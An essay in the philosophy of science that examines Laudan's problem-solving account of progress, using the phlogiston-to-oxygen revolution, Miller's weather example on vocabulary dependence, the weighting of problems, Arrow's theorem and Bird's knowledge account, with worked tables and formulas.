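Worrall would rather not have a separate category of obviated questions. He prefers to answer a loaded question with a plain no, even when a man who has never beaten his wife is asked whether he has stopped. The oxygen theory can then answer no to "Does burning iron give off phlogiston?" But it can also answer no to "Does this iron contain one ounce of phlogiston?", and to the same question about two ounces, three ounces and so on. It would answer infinitely many questions about phlogiston without explaining anything. Worrall accepts that his proposal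 brings the questions a theory answers closer to Popper's list, which is the theory's consequences with question marks added. Grünbaum's argument had already ruled out that list as a measure.

One could go further and count the removal of a question as progress. On the problem-solving view as *The Noetic Approach* describes it, science progresses by reducing the number or importance of its unsolved problems, and it can do so by eliminating or downgrading problems that perhaps cannot be solved. In Laudan's sum, however, eliminating a question that nobody has answered gains nothing, because such a question was never an anomaly. And the question about metals had an answer, so chemists who downgraded it were not removing an unsolvable problem.

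### Counting in different vocabularies

The philosopher David Miller raised a similar difficulty for truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. He showed that a natural measure of closeness, the number of mistakes in a theory, can depend on the language used to state the theory.

His example concerns the weather. Suppose it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Theory A says that it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory B says that it is cold, dry and still. A makes one mistake and B makes three. Now call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. We can describe the same weather, and state the same two theories, in these words:

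| | First vocabulary | Second vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| The actual weather | Hot, rainy, windy | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
| Theory A | Cold, rainy, windy | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan |
| Theory B | Cold, dry, still | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
| Facts A gets right | 2 | 0 |
| Facts B gets right | 0 | 2 |

*Verisimilitude Vindicated*, which defends truthlikeness against Miller, works through the second vocabulary and finds the same reversal. Each column lists three facts, and both describe the same situation, so the reversal doesn't come from splitting one problem into several. If each fact is a problem that a theory solves by entailing it, A solves two more problems than B in one vocabulary and two fewer in the other.

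There is no logical reason to treat "rainy" as basic and "Minnesotan" as an artificial word for a combination of heat and rain. Someone who grew up with "Minnesotan" could call "rainy" the artificial word and define it as "either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan".

Counting every fact that can be stated in either vocabulary doesn't help either. There are eight possible combinations of hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. If we ignore differences of wording, a statement about the weather is determined by which of the eight it is true in, so there are $2^8 = 256$ statements. A statement follows from theory A and is also true if it holds both in the weather A describes and in the actual weather. It may hold or fail in each of the other six, so there are $2^6 = 64$ such statements. The same calculation gives 64 for theory B. The theories therefore tie, even though all the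 sets are finite, and we can rank A above B only by leaving some facts out of the count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on truthlikeness discusses two replies to Miller, one of which is that some vocabularies are better because they pick out the genuine features of the world. On this reply, the basic terms of our best physical theory are our best guess at those features. To the objection that we may not know which features are genuine, the article answers that we could give each candidate a probability and average over them.

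This reply is less helpful when two paradigms are competing. Chemists who disagree about whether phlogiston exists also disagree about which features of metals are basic, and the terms of the best current theory are usually those of the winning side. Laudan could hardly use this reply anyway, since he thought nobody could tell whether a theory was getting closer to the truth.

The other reply, from the logician Pavel Tichý, is that sentences in one vocabulary do not mean the same as their supposed translations in the other. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one respect, while their translations differ in three. If these distances are part of what the sentences mean, the translations are wrong, and the two counts do not contradict each other because they are about different things. This would preserve the count within each vocabulary but make a count across vocabularies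 impossible. According to the article, classical mechanics can start from mass and position or from mass and momentum, and on this view physicists who made different choices might not be able to compare their theories.

### Ways of fixing the division

In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles (1978) asked how far one can identify a problem with the constraints on its solution, the conditions that an acceptable answer must meet. He examined the problem of black-body radiation between 1859 and 1900. A black body absorbs all the radiation that reaches it, and physicists wanted to know how the energy it gives off is spread over different wavelengths. Gustav Kirchhoff argued in 1859 that this distribution depends only on temperature, not on what the body is made of. Later work added that the total energy rises with the fourth power of the temperature. Wilhelm Wien's formula of 1896 agreed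 with the measurements then available. New measurements at long wavelengths contradicted it in 1900, and Max Planck found a formula that fitted all the measurements.

If a problem is just its set of constraints, the new measurements created a new problem. Wien had solved the problem of 1896, and Planck solved both that problem and the problem of 1900, so Planck leads two to one. If there was only ever one problem, Planck leads one to nothing. Planck ranks ahead either way because his formula meets every constraint that Wien's met and some that Wien's did not.

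But rival paradigms can impose conflicting constraints. Suppose phlogiston chemists held that any explanation of why metals are alike must name a common ingredient, and Lavoisier's followers held that it must not. If a problem is a set of constraints, the two sides never had the same problem, and nobody could say that one had solved a problem that the other had not. To avoid this, we would need to know which constraints are essential to a problem, which is again a question about how to individuate problems. According to *CIRS*, a bibliography of educational research, Nickles returned to the subject in 1981 with 33 criteria for an adequate theory of problems, used them to criticise Laudan's theory and offered his own.

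Laudan himself mentioned the logic of questions, which logicians also call erotetic logic, as a possible help in explaining how problems arise. A common approach in this field is to identify a question with its set of possible answers. This gives an exact rule for when two sentences ask the same question, which is more than Laudan had. It does not say how many questions there are. "What is the weather like?", in Miller's example, has eight possible answers, so it is one question. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to settle it, and there are

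$$\frac{8!}{2^3 \cdot 3!} = 840$$

different sets of three that will do so. (One can match the eight answers with the eight patterns of yes and no in $8!$ ways, and then divide because neither the order of the questions nor swapping yes and no matters.) Asking about heat, rain and wind is one of the 840, and asking whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan is another. For every set that puts theory A ahead, there is one that puts theory B ahead, which we can find by exchanging the places of the two theories. The logic of questions treats all of these sets alike.

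We could instead split a problem only if some theory solves one part of it and not another. If phlogiston theory had explained why metals shine but not why they bend, those would be two problems. This rule fails when there are only two theories. Everything that only the new theory solves would be a single problem, because neither theory solves one part of it without the rest. The same would be true of everything that only the old theory solves, so every comparison with both gains and losses would be tied at one problem each. Adding more theories would break some of these ties, but for a bad reason. A third theory that explained only the shine of metals would split the old theory's success in two and put the old theory ahead by two to one, although neither the old theory nor the new one had changed.

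Another suggestion is to describe phenomena only in terms that both sides accept. Chemists on both sides could put a piece of metal on a balance before and after heating it, or see that it shines. This keeps questions about the amount of phlogiston in iron off the list, and it helps to establish whether a loss has occurred. But Miller's problem can arise within a shared language, even if everyone agrees on the measurements. Suppose scientists have measured two quantities, $x$ and $y$, and theories P and Q predict them as follows:

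| | $x$ | $y$ | $x-y$ | $x-2y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Theory P | 22 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| Theory Q | 21 | 4 | 17 | 13 |

Q is closer on both $x$ and $y$, and P is closer on both $x-y$ and $x-2y$. Each pair of quantities determines the other. If a prediction within 1 of the measured value counts as a solution, Q solves two problems and P none on the first pair, while P solves one and Q none on the second. *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* applies a variant of Miller's argument about the accuracy of predictions to the accuracy of degrees of belief. Scientists often have good reasons to care about one pair of quantities and not the other, but those reasons are judgements of importance, which were supposed to be combined with the number of problems solved, not to replace it.

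Finally, the two sides could agree on how to divide the problems before they compare their theories. This would at least stop anyone from splitting problems after seeing the result. But a new theory often solves problems that nobody had thought to list. A list of chemical problems from the mid-eighteenth century would have contained most of the losses and few of the gains. By the time anyone could have added the gains, everyone would have known which divisions favoured which side. Early agreement also does not make a division correct. In the first example, the new theory would have come out ahead if the sides had agreed in advance to count two losses, and the old one if they had agreed to count eight.

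We can still say how much splitting a result can withstand. With 6 gains and 2 losses, splitting each lost problem into four parts reverses the ranking, and the metals alone provide that many parts. With a thousand gains and one loss, reversing it would mean splitting the lost problem into more than a thousand parts while leaving every gain whole, and it is hard to imagine a reason for doing so except to change the result. Splitting is therefore a much more serious objection to close counts than to lopsided ones. Somebody should still check how the thousand gains were counted, since they might all be observed positions of Mars, which could be counted as one problem.

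## How much each problem matters

If a problem's weight is divided among its parts, splitting the problem no longer changes the result, but the comparison then depends entirely on the weights. Laudan's 1977 book gives some general grounds for calling one problem more important than another.

### Laudan's rules for weighing problems

Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, lists four grounds on which Laudan considered an empirical problem important:

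1. Some theory has solved it, which makes it important for every rival theory.
2. It has been an anomaly for some theory, which makes solving it an achievement for any other.
3. It concerns a basic natural process, one to which scientists must reduce other processes.
4. It is more general than another problem, so that any solution to it would also solve the other. It then matters more than the other.

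Two further factors affect only anomalies, which matter more the further the theory's prediction is from the experimental result and the longer the theory has failed to solve them.

Laudan's account also implies reasons to give a problem less weight. A problem disappears if the community stops believing the supposed fact behind it, as happened with Kepler's six planets. It stops counting against a theory if it passes to another field, and it becomes less important if scientists change their minds about which processes are basic.

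The four general grounds don't help much in weighing a Kuhn loss. The first two apply to gains and losses alike, because any problem that only one of two theories has solved is an anomaly for the other. Generality rarely applies. For example, explaining why metals are alike would not explain why substances combine in fixed proportions, or the other way round, so neither problem is more general. The remaining ground is whether a problem concerns basic processes, and chemists disagreed about what those were. Phlogiston chemists looked for the principles that give substances their qualities, while Dalton's followers studied how atoms of definite weights combine.

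The grounds for weighting anomalies are more useful, but they conflict. The size of the error favours Lavoisier, because phlogiston theory made a wrong prediction about the weight of burning metals, while his chemistry only failed to explain why metals are alike. But if anomalies grow more serious with age, this failure should have counted more heavily against his successors with each decade, whereas they stopped counting it at all.

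These two grounds also complicate the earlier formula, in which a problem counts as much against the theory that fails to solve it as in favour of the theory that solves it. If a failure can become more serious with age while the weight of the rival's success stays the same, the formula is only approximate. I will still use it here for simplicity.

### Giving a lost problem no weight

Laudan holds that a research tradition helps determine what counts as a genuine problem, how important it is and what would solve it. Finnur Dellsén points out in *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* that, on this view, scientists can make progress without changing their theories, by deciding that an unsolved problem was a pseudo-problem or that a solution they used to reject is good enough.

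Only problems that a rival has solved count as anomalies, so the problems that supporters of a new theory would gain by dismissing are exactly its Kuhn losses. Suppose all problems weigh the same, there are no conceptual problems, and the new theory has 6 gains and 2 losses. It leads by $2(6-2) = 8$. If its supporters give the 2 lost problems a weight of zero, it leads by 12. With 2 gains and 6 losses, giving the lost problems zero weight would turn a deficit of 8 into a lead of 4 without anyone having explained anything new.

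Scientists can sometimes legitimately dismiss a question even though the fact behind it is real. The sun and the moon look almost the same size from the earth. Someone who believed God had arranged the heavens for human beings could explain this. Modern astronomers have no comparable explanation and regard the match as a coincidence, with good reason. The sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away, and the match will not last because the moon is slowly receding.

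Lavoisier's followers had no such evidence that the similarity among metals was a coincidence. They did not require an explanation for it, and the main reason seems to have been that they had accepted a theory that lacked one.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the reason for dropping the question would still hold if the new theory could answer it. The evidence that the sun and moon look the same size by coincidence doesn't depend on what astronomers can't explain. But if Lavoisier's chemistry had explained why metals shine, it is hard to believe his followers would have called the explanation worthless. Chemists didn't dismiss the explanation they found in the twentieth century.

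A chemist in 1800 could still have said that the question was too hard for the time being and that combining weights were better to work on. This would have been a good reason to pursue other problems, but the loss still counts when we compare what the two theories had explained.

### Different standards, different weights

Doppelt thinks that even chemists who were entirely fair to each other might have disagreed about the weights. His argument, which he develops from Kuhn, goes roughly as follows:

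1. A paradigm includes standards for what an adequate theory in its field must explain.
2. Those standards determine how much each problem matters.
3. Rival paradigms can have different standards, even if they share much of their language and data.
4. Values that all scientists share, such as accuracy and simplicity, don't remove the difference, because each paradigm applies them in its own way.
5. Each side can therefore have good reasons for judging itself ahead, and at the time it is no more rational to accept the new paradigm than to keep the old one.

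The chemists illustrate the fourth step. According to Doppelt, both sides valued explanations that unify different phenomena but disagreed about which phenomena needed unifying. For phlogiston chemists these included the qualities of substances, and for Dalton's followers they were weights and proportions.

The table below shows the scores for the case under both sets of standards. The weights are invented for illustration. A central problem gets 3, a minor one gets 1, and a question that chemistry does not need to answer gets 0.

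| Problem | Theory that solves it | Weight by the older standards | Weight by the newer standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why metals are alike | Phlogiston theory | 3 | 0 |
| Why metals get heavier when they burn | The new chemistry | 1 | 3 |
| Why substances combine in fixed proportions | The new chemistry | 1 | 3 |
| **Gains minus losses of the new chemistry** | | **−1** | **6** |

The two sides agree about which theory solved which problem, yet each finds itself ahead. The new chemistry's lead is more secure. If Dalton's followers gave the metals a weight of 3 instead of 0, the new chemistry would still lead by 3. If phlogiston chemists gave the two weight problems 2 each instead of 1, the new chemistry would lead by 1 even by their standards. This depends on the numbers I chose, but it shows that a disagreement about standards need not be a deadlock.

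The last step of the argument also requires that neither set of standards be better than the other, since two sides can each have their own standards without those standards being equally good. Most of Doppelt's critics try to show how scientists could have reasons to prefer some standards to others.

### Whether standards can change for good reasons

The philosophers Israel Scheffler and Harvey Siegel appealed to standards that do not belong to any one paradigm, such as accurate prediction and wide explanatory scope. As Doppelt notes, Kuhn agreed that all scientists value these standards, but thought a revolution changes what they mean in practice. Even when both sides value accuracy, they can disagree about how far a measurement may differ from a prediction before the prediction counts as a failure.

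Koertge wanted a theory of which supposed facts scientists ought to take seriously. Without one, she thought, a community could make progress simply by having bad standards. She imagined two inmates of a madhouse who have both read Laudan. One wonders why he is Napoleon. The other explains that the first inmate is the greatest person who ever lived, and that Napoleon was too. An answer counts as a solution in this madhouse if it pleases the inmates, so they have solved a problem and can move on to the next one, which is why Napoleon has no white horse.

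Laudan replied that standards can change without all being equally good. Scientists should judge theories by the best methodology available at the time, and in a given context they can usually tell that some principles have better arguments than others.

Moser argues that it is circular to choose the best standards by how much progress they have produced. Laudan defined rational choice in terms of progress, and progress in terms of adequate solutions to problems. But he also held that what counts as an adequate solution depends on the standards of rationality that scientists accept at the time. The same difficulty affects weights, because if we need them to measure progress, we can't choose them by seeing which research tradition has progressed most.

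Laudan offered a different account in *Science and Values* (1984), which *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* (Cíntora 1999) examines in detail. In Laudan's account, scientists justify their theories by their methods, and their methods by showing that they serve the aims of science. But a discovery about the world can also show that a method is unreliable or that an aim is unachievable, so none of the three is the foundation for the others. Theories, methods and aims usually change at different times, so scientists can argue about one while taking the others for granted.

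This is a reply to the idea that a paradigm's theories, standards and aims must be accepted or rejected together. If they don't have to be, two scientists who disagree about standards may still share enough aims and factual beliefs to resolve their disagreement.

Doppelt describes one of Laudan's examples. Many Newtonians accepted only generalisations from observation and distrusted any inference to unobservable things. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, scientists became increasingly interested in explaining electrical, magnetic, chemical and optical phenomena, and the most successful explanations involved invisible ethers. Supporters of these theories, such as Georges-Louis Le Sage, defended a wider standard, which allowed scientists to infer an unobservable cause if the observed facts followed from it. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid kept to the older standard and denied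 that the ether theories were knowledge. Those who already wanted the phenomena explained and admired the ether theories had a good reason to accept the wider standard, and they could do so without rejecting anything Newton had achieved.

I think this shows that standards can change for good reasons, but it doesn't quite answer the argument about chemistry. The ether theorists added a way of supporting theories to the one they already had, whereas chemists who stopped asking why metals are alike dropped a requirement. Even if the chemists had a good reason to start caring about combining weights, they would need a further reason to drop the question about metals.

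Laudan suggested how scientists could criticise an aim. According to Cíntora, he required aims to be achievable, to be consistent with one another, and to allow much of a discipline's exemplary work to count as science. An aim fails the first requirement if it is impossible, if nobody can say clearly what it is, or if nobody could tell whether they had achieved it.

These requirements would not have given chemists a reason to stop trying to explain the qualities of metals. The aim of explaining the qualities of substances turned out to be achievable, and it was consistent with the aim of explaining their weights. The requirement to respect exemplary work might even have favoured keeping that aim, if such work included the phlogiston chemists' explanations. The two sides disagreed, among other things, about whether it did.

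Cíntora objects that the first two requirements would allow absurd aims, such as gathering data at random. The third requirement is supposed to exclude such aims, but Laudan doesn't say how much exemplary work new aims must preserve. He also seems to identify exemplary work by its success in prediction and control. Cíntora replies that prediction and control are themselves aims, so Laudan must justify them too if he wants to avoid relativism.

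Doppelt raises a similar difficulty for philosophers who want to use the history of science to find out which methods work best. They first have to decide what the methods are for, but scientists have had different aims, including explanation, prediction, unity and simplicity.

He also objects to Laudan's earlier weighting rules, under which a problem becomes more important when rivals solve it. By that standard, the problems that made Lavoisier's and Dalton's reputations should have had little weight, since earlier chemists hardly knew of them, yet chemists treated them as central. But the rule would also lower the weight of the losses, because Lavoisier's followers had not solved the problem of the metals. The rule would count against the new chemistry only if several rival theories before Lavoisier had already explained the qualities of metals, and so raised that problem's importance.

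Doppelt is right that Laudan never found a neutral way of setting the weights, but the two sides may still have had some shared aims to appeal to. If both wanted to predict the results of chemical reactions, for instance, that aim would favour the new chemistry, because a chemist who knows the proportions in which substances combine can calculate how much of each to use. A phlogiston chemist could accept that and still think explaining the qualities of metals mattered more.

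### How much more a loss would have to matter

Even if nobody can agree on the weights, we can work out how unequal they would have to be to change the result. Suppose the new theory has $g$ gains, each with a weight of 1, and $l$ losses, each with a weight of $w$. If the two theories' conceptual problems weigh the same, the new theory leads when

$$g > wl, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w < \frac{g}{l}.$$

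With 6 gains and 2 losses, the break-even weight is 3, so the old theory comes out ahead only if a lost problem matters more than three times as much as a gained one. If the weights vary within each group, the same condition applies to the average weights. Splitting each lost problem into $k$ parts also gives the same condition, because counting a problem $k$ times has the same effect as giving it $k$ times the weight.

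Conceptual problems can move the break-even point. Suppose those of the new theory weigh $d$ more than those of the old one. In Laudan's sum, the new theory's lead is $2(g - wl) - d$, so it is ahead when

$$w < \frac{g - d/2}{l}.$$

If $d = 4$, the break-even weight falls from 3 to 2.

The same reasoning applies to the chemists who preferred Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had one. If the theories were otherwise equal, the chemists' choice fits Laudan's account only if Lavoisier's one problem, the acidity of the hydrogen halides, outweighed Liebig's three combined.

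This is plausible. Hydrochloric acid, hydrogen chloride dissolved in water, was very familiar, and its only oxygen is in the water. Someone who thinks that oxygen makes things acidic can hardly treat it as a minor exception. On the other hand, *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* points out that the modern Lux–Flood classification, in which an acid is a substance that accepts oxide ions, has revived the conceptual merits of Lavoisier's scheme.

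However, we need evidence for the weights besides the chemists' preference itself. If we infer from that preference that Lavoisier's problem weighed more than three times as much as each of Liebig's, we can't then use that weight to show that the preference was rational. If we could choose the weights freely, Laudan's account would fit a preference for either theory, as long as each had an advantage over the other, such as a problem that only it had solved.

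A more cautious approach is to say that one theory is ahead only if it comes out ahead on every reasonable weighting. Suppose we can agree that no problem matters more than $r$ times as much as any other, and let the weights range from 1 to $r$. The worst case for the new theory is that every gain weighs 1 and every loss weighs $r$. It is therefore ahead on every weighting if

$$g > rl.$$

Suppose one problem could reasonably matter at most $r$ times as much as another. With 6 gains and 2 losses, the new theory is ahead on every reasonable weighting as long as $r$ is less than 3. If $r$ is 5, the weightings disagree, and we should say that neither theory is ahead. With a thousand gains and one loss, the new theory is ahead even if $r$ is 999.

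This approach doesn't require anyone to choose a single correct weighting, but it does require limits on which weightings are reasonable. If we allowed every weighting, including those that give some problems no weight, a single loss would always prevent a verdict for the new theory, because some weighting would count that loss and none of the gains. The new theory would be ahead on every weighting only if it had lost nothing, and even then we would have to require that some gain mattered. That would make cumulative retention a requirement for progress, which Laudan rejected, so he has to rule out some weightings.

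Two limits on the weights seem fair to both sides. A problem should get at least as much weight as any of its special cases, and nobody should give a problem zero weight merely because their theory can't solve it. In the table above, the second limit would rule out the zero for the metals. Raising it to 1 would reduce the new chemistry's lead by the newer standards from 6 to 5, but the older standards would still put phlogiston theory ahead. To choose between the theories, we would also need a reason to reject the older weights.

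### Combining several criteria

Scientists may not be able to assign numerical weights. They can often say that one theory is simpler or more accurate than another but not by how much, in which case they have to combine several rankings into one.

Kuhn named five criteria for choosing a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists who accept all five can still choose different theories, because they may weight the criteria differently. He thought there were many acceptable ways of combining the criteria and no neutral way of picking one. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) considers the more worrying possibility that there is no acceptable way to combine them.

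His argument uses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about combining the preferences of voters. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. Simplicity, for example, ranks them from the simplest to the most complicated. Arrow's conditions for an acceptable rule then become:

- The rule must produce an overall ranking whatever the rankings by the separate criteria are.
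- If every criterion ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking must do so too.
- No single criterion may always override the rest.
- The overall ranking of two theories may depend only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on how they rank any third theory.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions if there are at least three alternatives. A simple majority vote shows how trouble can arise. Suppose three criteria rank theories P, Q and R like this:

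| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P | Q | R |
| Simplicity | Q | R | P |
| Scope | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on two of the three criteria, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. Majority voting therefore gives no ranking, because each theory loses to one of the others. Any other rule will also break at least one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

If there are only two theories, the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority of criteria can decide between them without producing a cycle. Kuhn's difficulty remains, though, because someone might reasonably want to give accuracy more weight than the other criteria.

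Okasha's preferred solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who allowed such a rule to use more information than rankings. A Bayesian, for example, multiplies the probability a theory had before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Both are numbers, so a large advantage on one can make up for a small disadvantage on the other. We don't always need to measure criteria in the same units, because it is sometimes enough to know that a change of theory would increase simplicity by a larger percentage than it would reduce the fit with the data.

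Laudan's sum also uses more than rankings, since it puts solved problems, anomalies and conceptual problems on a single scale of importance. It therefore avoids Arrow's result, but it does so by assuming that we can compare the importance of different problems, which the two sides in Doppelt's argument disagree about.

Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects that scientists rarely have the extra information this solution requires. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely agrees and says he had claimed only that the solution works in some cases.

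The philosopher Michael Morreau denies that the threat arises. As Okasha reports it, Morreau argues that a theory's simplicity is essential to it. If P is simpler than Q, that could not have been otherwise, so a rule need not handle cases in which Q is simpler. Different data could have changed which theory fits better, but this is not enough to justify Arrow's first condition, which requires the rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. Okasha finds the claim about simplicity plausible at first sight but questions how much follows from it.

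*Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem 2026) considers grading theories on each criterion instead of ranking them. If scientists could agree on what makes a theory "good" or "poor" in each respect, grades would give them more information than a ranking. But they would still have to decide whether good accuracy makes up for poor scope.

Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that a more nuanced view of what rationality requires lets us avoid Okasha's conclusion. We could relax the requirement that every pair of theories be ranked. Suppose we rank one theory above another only if it is better on every criterion. This rule satisfies all four of Arrow's conditions, except that it may leave some pairs unranked. Phlogiston theory and the chemistry that replaced it are such a pair if one criterion is how well a theory explains the qualities of substances and another is how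 well it explains their weights.

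## Whether solutions from a false theory count

The comparisons so far have included phlogiston theory's explanation of why metals are alike among its solutions, although phlogiston does not exist. If a false explanation solves nothing, Lavoisier's followers lost no solution by giving this one up, and nobody has to count the problems it solved or judge how much they mattered.

Laudan counted solutions from false theories because he required only that a theory entail the puzzling fact. He thought that nobody could recognise a true theory, and he wanted a standard of progress that scientists could apply. He also argued that scientists readily grant that Ptolemy explained the backward motion of the planets and that the geologist Charles Lyell had a mechanism for changes of climate, though they regard both theories as false. And during a dispute, we want to say that both sides offer solutions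 to the same problem. If only true theories could solve problems, at most one of two contradictory theories could do so.

In *Some Problems about Solving Problems*, Mellor (1981) noticed that Laudan used the past tense when he wrote that Ptolemy's theory "solved" the problem. If a theory need not be true to solve a problem, Ptolemy's should still solve this one, yet no astronomer would now offer it as a solution. Mellor thought that we cannot believe we have a solution without believing that the solution is true. On his view, a chemist who adopted Lavoisier's theory lost only something he had thought was an explanation.

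Mellor also asked why connecting springs wouldn't explain falling bodies as well as gravity does. Laudan can answer that a theory of springs might entail that stones fall but would do badly on comets and tides. He has less to say about why he required entailment. Mellor objected that entailment only passes on a theory's truth, so it is odd to insist on it when there may be no truth to pass on. Laudan replied that one sentence can entail another even if we don't know whether either is true. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why a theory should get credit for entailing a fact.

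Koertge's madhouse example shows how little entailment requires, because the explanation of why the inmate is Napoleon is a valid argument. It therefore passes Laudan's entailment test, which he said was exact and kept him from having to accept just anything. Laudan's other reply, that some methodologies are better than others, is more useful, because nobody could defend the rule that a solution is whatever pleases the person who asked. Koertge wanted to distinguish a solution, which needs only the right logical form, from an adequate solution, which must also fit what people know at the time. Under that distinction, the phlogiston chemists' explanation could have been adequate in 1770 and inadequate in 1800.

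Laudan's argument from our inability to recognise truth also has a gap. Chemists can know that phlogiston theory is false without knowing that their own theory is true. We could therefore stop counting a theory's solutions once scientists have good reason to reject it, but this would favour whichever theory is current, because scientists already know what is wrong with the old theory and have yet to find most of what is wrong with the new one. Lavoisier's chemistry, for example, included the false claim that oxygen makes things acidic. If we excluded only the rejected theory's solutions, every revolution would appear to bring gains without losses.

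### Goat's blood and diamonds

In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argued that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. His best-known objection to Kuhn and Laudan concerns Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century French scholar who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. Laudan had used the example in his book to show that someone can have an empirical problem even when there is no fact to explain.

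Suppose Oresme adopts a theory from which it follows that goat's blood splits diamonds. He already believed that it does and wanted an explanation, so by Laudan's definition he had a problem and has now solved it. If nothing else changes, his theories have become more effective, and science has progressed. Bird finds this absurd, because Oresme has only added a false theory to a false belief.

Bird then imagines a student who shows that the solution is false. Islas (2014) explains Bird's argument in *Reevaluando el progreso científico como resolución de problemas*: Kuhn and Laudan must say that science had a solution before the student's discovery and lost it afterwards, so the student set science back. Bird thinks progress begins with the student's discovery.

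The same difficulty can arise when all the facts are real. Suppose a false theory solves 10 problems, and its true replacement at first solves only 4, including 3 of those 10. The new theory has 1 gain and 7 losses. If all problems have equal weight and there are no conceptual problems, the new theory scores $2(7-1) = 12$ lower on Laudan's formula, so the change counts as a step backwards.

Laudan would probably have accepted this result. He thought it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, though it is now rational to accept a rather similar theory. Geologists could still reasonably have worked on Wegener's theory. This is sensible advice for people who can't know which theory will succeed, but Bird was asking whether science had improved, and science might improve before anyone can tell.

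Islas defends Kuhn and Laudan by saying that solutions are adequate or inadequate, not true or false, so the student could refute Oresme only in Bird's terms. Laudan could not have said quite this, because he called himself a realist and held that scientific theories are true or false. The defense also doesn't help with the diamond example, because anyone can put a diamond in hot goat's blood and see that it doesn't split, and a theory that entails otherwise is inadequate by almost any standard.

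Islas also points out that scientists sometimes stop regarding a problem as genuine, and that losing particular problems and solutions doesn't mean losing the ability to solve problems. This is a better defence. Once nobody believes that goat's blood splits diamonds, there is no empirical problem about why it does. If we judge both dates by the later list of problems, Oresme never had a success for the student to undo.

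Laudan can even give the student some credit. People have now observed that a diamond stays whole in hot blood. If someone thinks this needs explaining, a theory on which blood has no effect on hard stones solves the problem, and the problem becomes an anomaly for Oresme's theory. Scientists who switch from Oresme's theory to the other one therefore make progress by Laudan's standard.

Laudan's definition allows the credit Oresme received before the discovery, because it requires only a "putative" state of affairs. But when Laudan argued that a theory has finitely many solved problems, he counted only states of affairs that someone had already observed, and nobody had observed goat's blood splitting a diamond. Under this stricter wording, Oresme would get no credit. Ptolemy would still get credit for explaining the backward motion of the planets, which really happens, and phlogiston theory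 for explaining why metals are alike.

Bird's diamond example is a poor guide to the phlogiston case, because Oresme was wrong about both the supposed fact and its explanation, whereas phlogiston chemists were right that metals are alike and wrong only about why. The example gives us a reason to require that a solved problem be about a real fact, but we need a further argument to show that a false theory can't solve such a problem.

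### Closeness to the truth

Defining scientific progress as the discovery of truths is too simple, as Dellsén explains using the history of atomic theory. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson discovered that they contain electrons, but he thought the electrons sat in a positively charged substance that filled the atom. Ernest Rutherford put most of the atom's mass in a small nucleus, and Bohr then revised Rutherford's theory. Each theory was an improvement, but all of them were false. If we give false theories no credit, we have to exclude these gains as well as the losses.

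The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto avoids this by defining progress as an increase in truthlikeness. To measure it, we choose a language and list all the complete descriptions of the world that it allows. One of them, $C^*$, is correct. A theory $T$ rules out some descriptions and leaves others open, and its truthlikeness $Tr(T, C^*)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the open ones resemble $C^*$. Replacing $T$ with $T'$ is progress precisely when

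$$Tr(T', C^*) > Tr(T, C^*).$$

On this account, dropping a falsehood is not a loss, but scientists may drop something true along with it. Modern chemists explain many of the common properties of metals by electrons that move freely through them. Phlogiston chemists were therefore right that metals have something special in common, though wrong about what it is. Suppose, for simplicity, that Lavoisier's followers denied this and that only three claims matter:

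| Claim | Correct answer | Phlogiston theory | Lavoisier's chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals are alike because of something special in their make-up | Yes | Yes | No |
| A burning metal gives off matter | No | Yes | No |
| A burning metal takes up matter from the air | Yes | No | Yes |

If truthlikeness is the share of correct answers, it rises from $1/3$ for phlogiston theory to $2/3$ for Lavoisier's chemistry, so the change is progress despite one real loss. But if the first claim matters $w$ times as much as each of the others, phlogiston theory scores $w/(w+2)$ and Lavoisier's chemistry scores $2/(w+2)$, so the new theory is closer to the truth only if $w$ is less than 2. The problem of weights therefore recurs, and Miller's objection about the choice of vocabulary also applies.

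Niiniluoto's account does have an answer to Laudan's complaint that nobody can tell whether a theory is getting closer to the truth. We can estimate a theory's truthlikeness from the evidence $E$ by giving each possible description $C_i$ a probability and taking the weighted average:

$$ExTr(T, E) = \sum_i Pr(C_i \mid E)\, Tr(T, C_i).$$

A change can then be progress even if the evidence suggests that it isn't. This fits the case of the true theory that at first solves only 4 problems. It takes science closer to the truth, but scientists might reasonably think otherwise until it has solved more. Laudan would object to the probabilities, since he saw no reason to regard any scientific theory as even probably true.

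### Knowledge

For Bird, progress requires scientists to have adequate evidence as well as to get closer to the truth. His example is René Blondlot, a French physicist who believed, based on very unreliable observations, that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Bird thinks that even if N-rays had existed, Blondlot's belief would not have been progress. Dellsén reports some evidence that many people share this intuition, though not everyone does.

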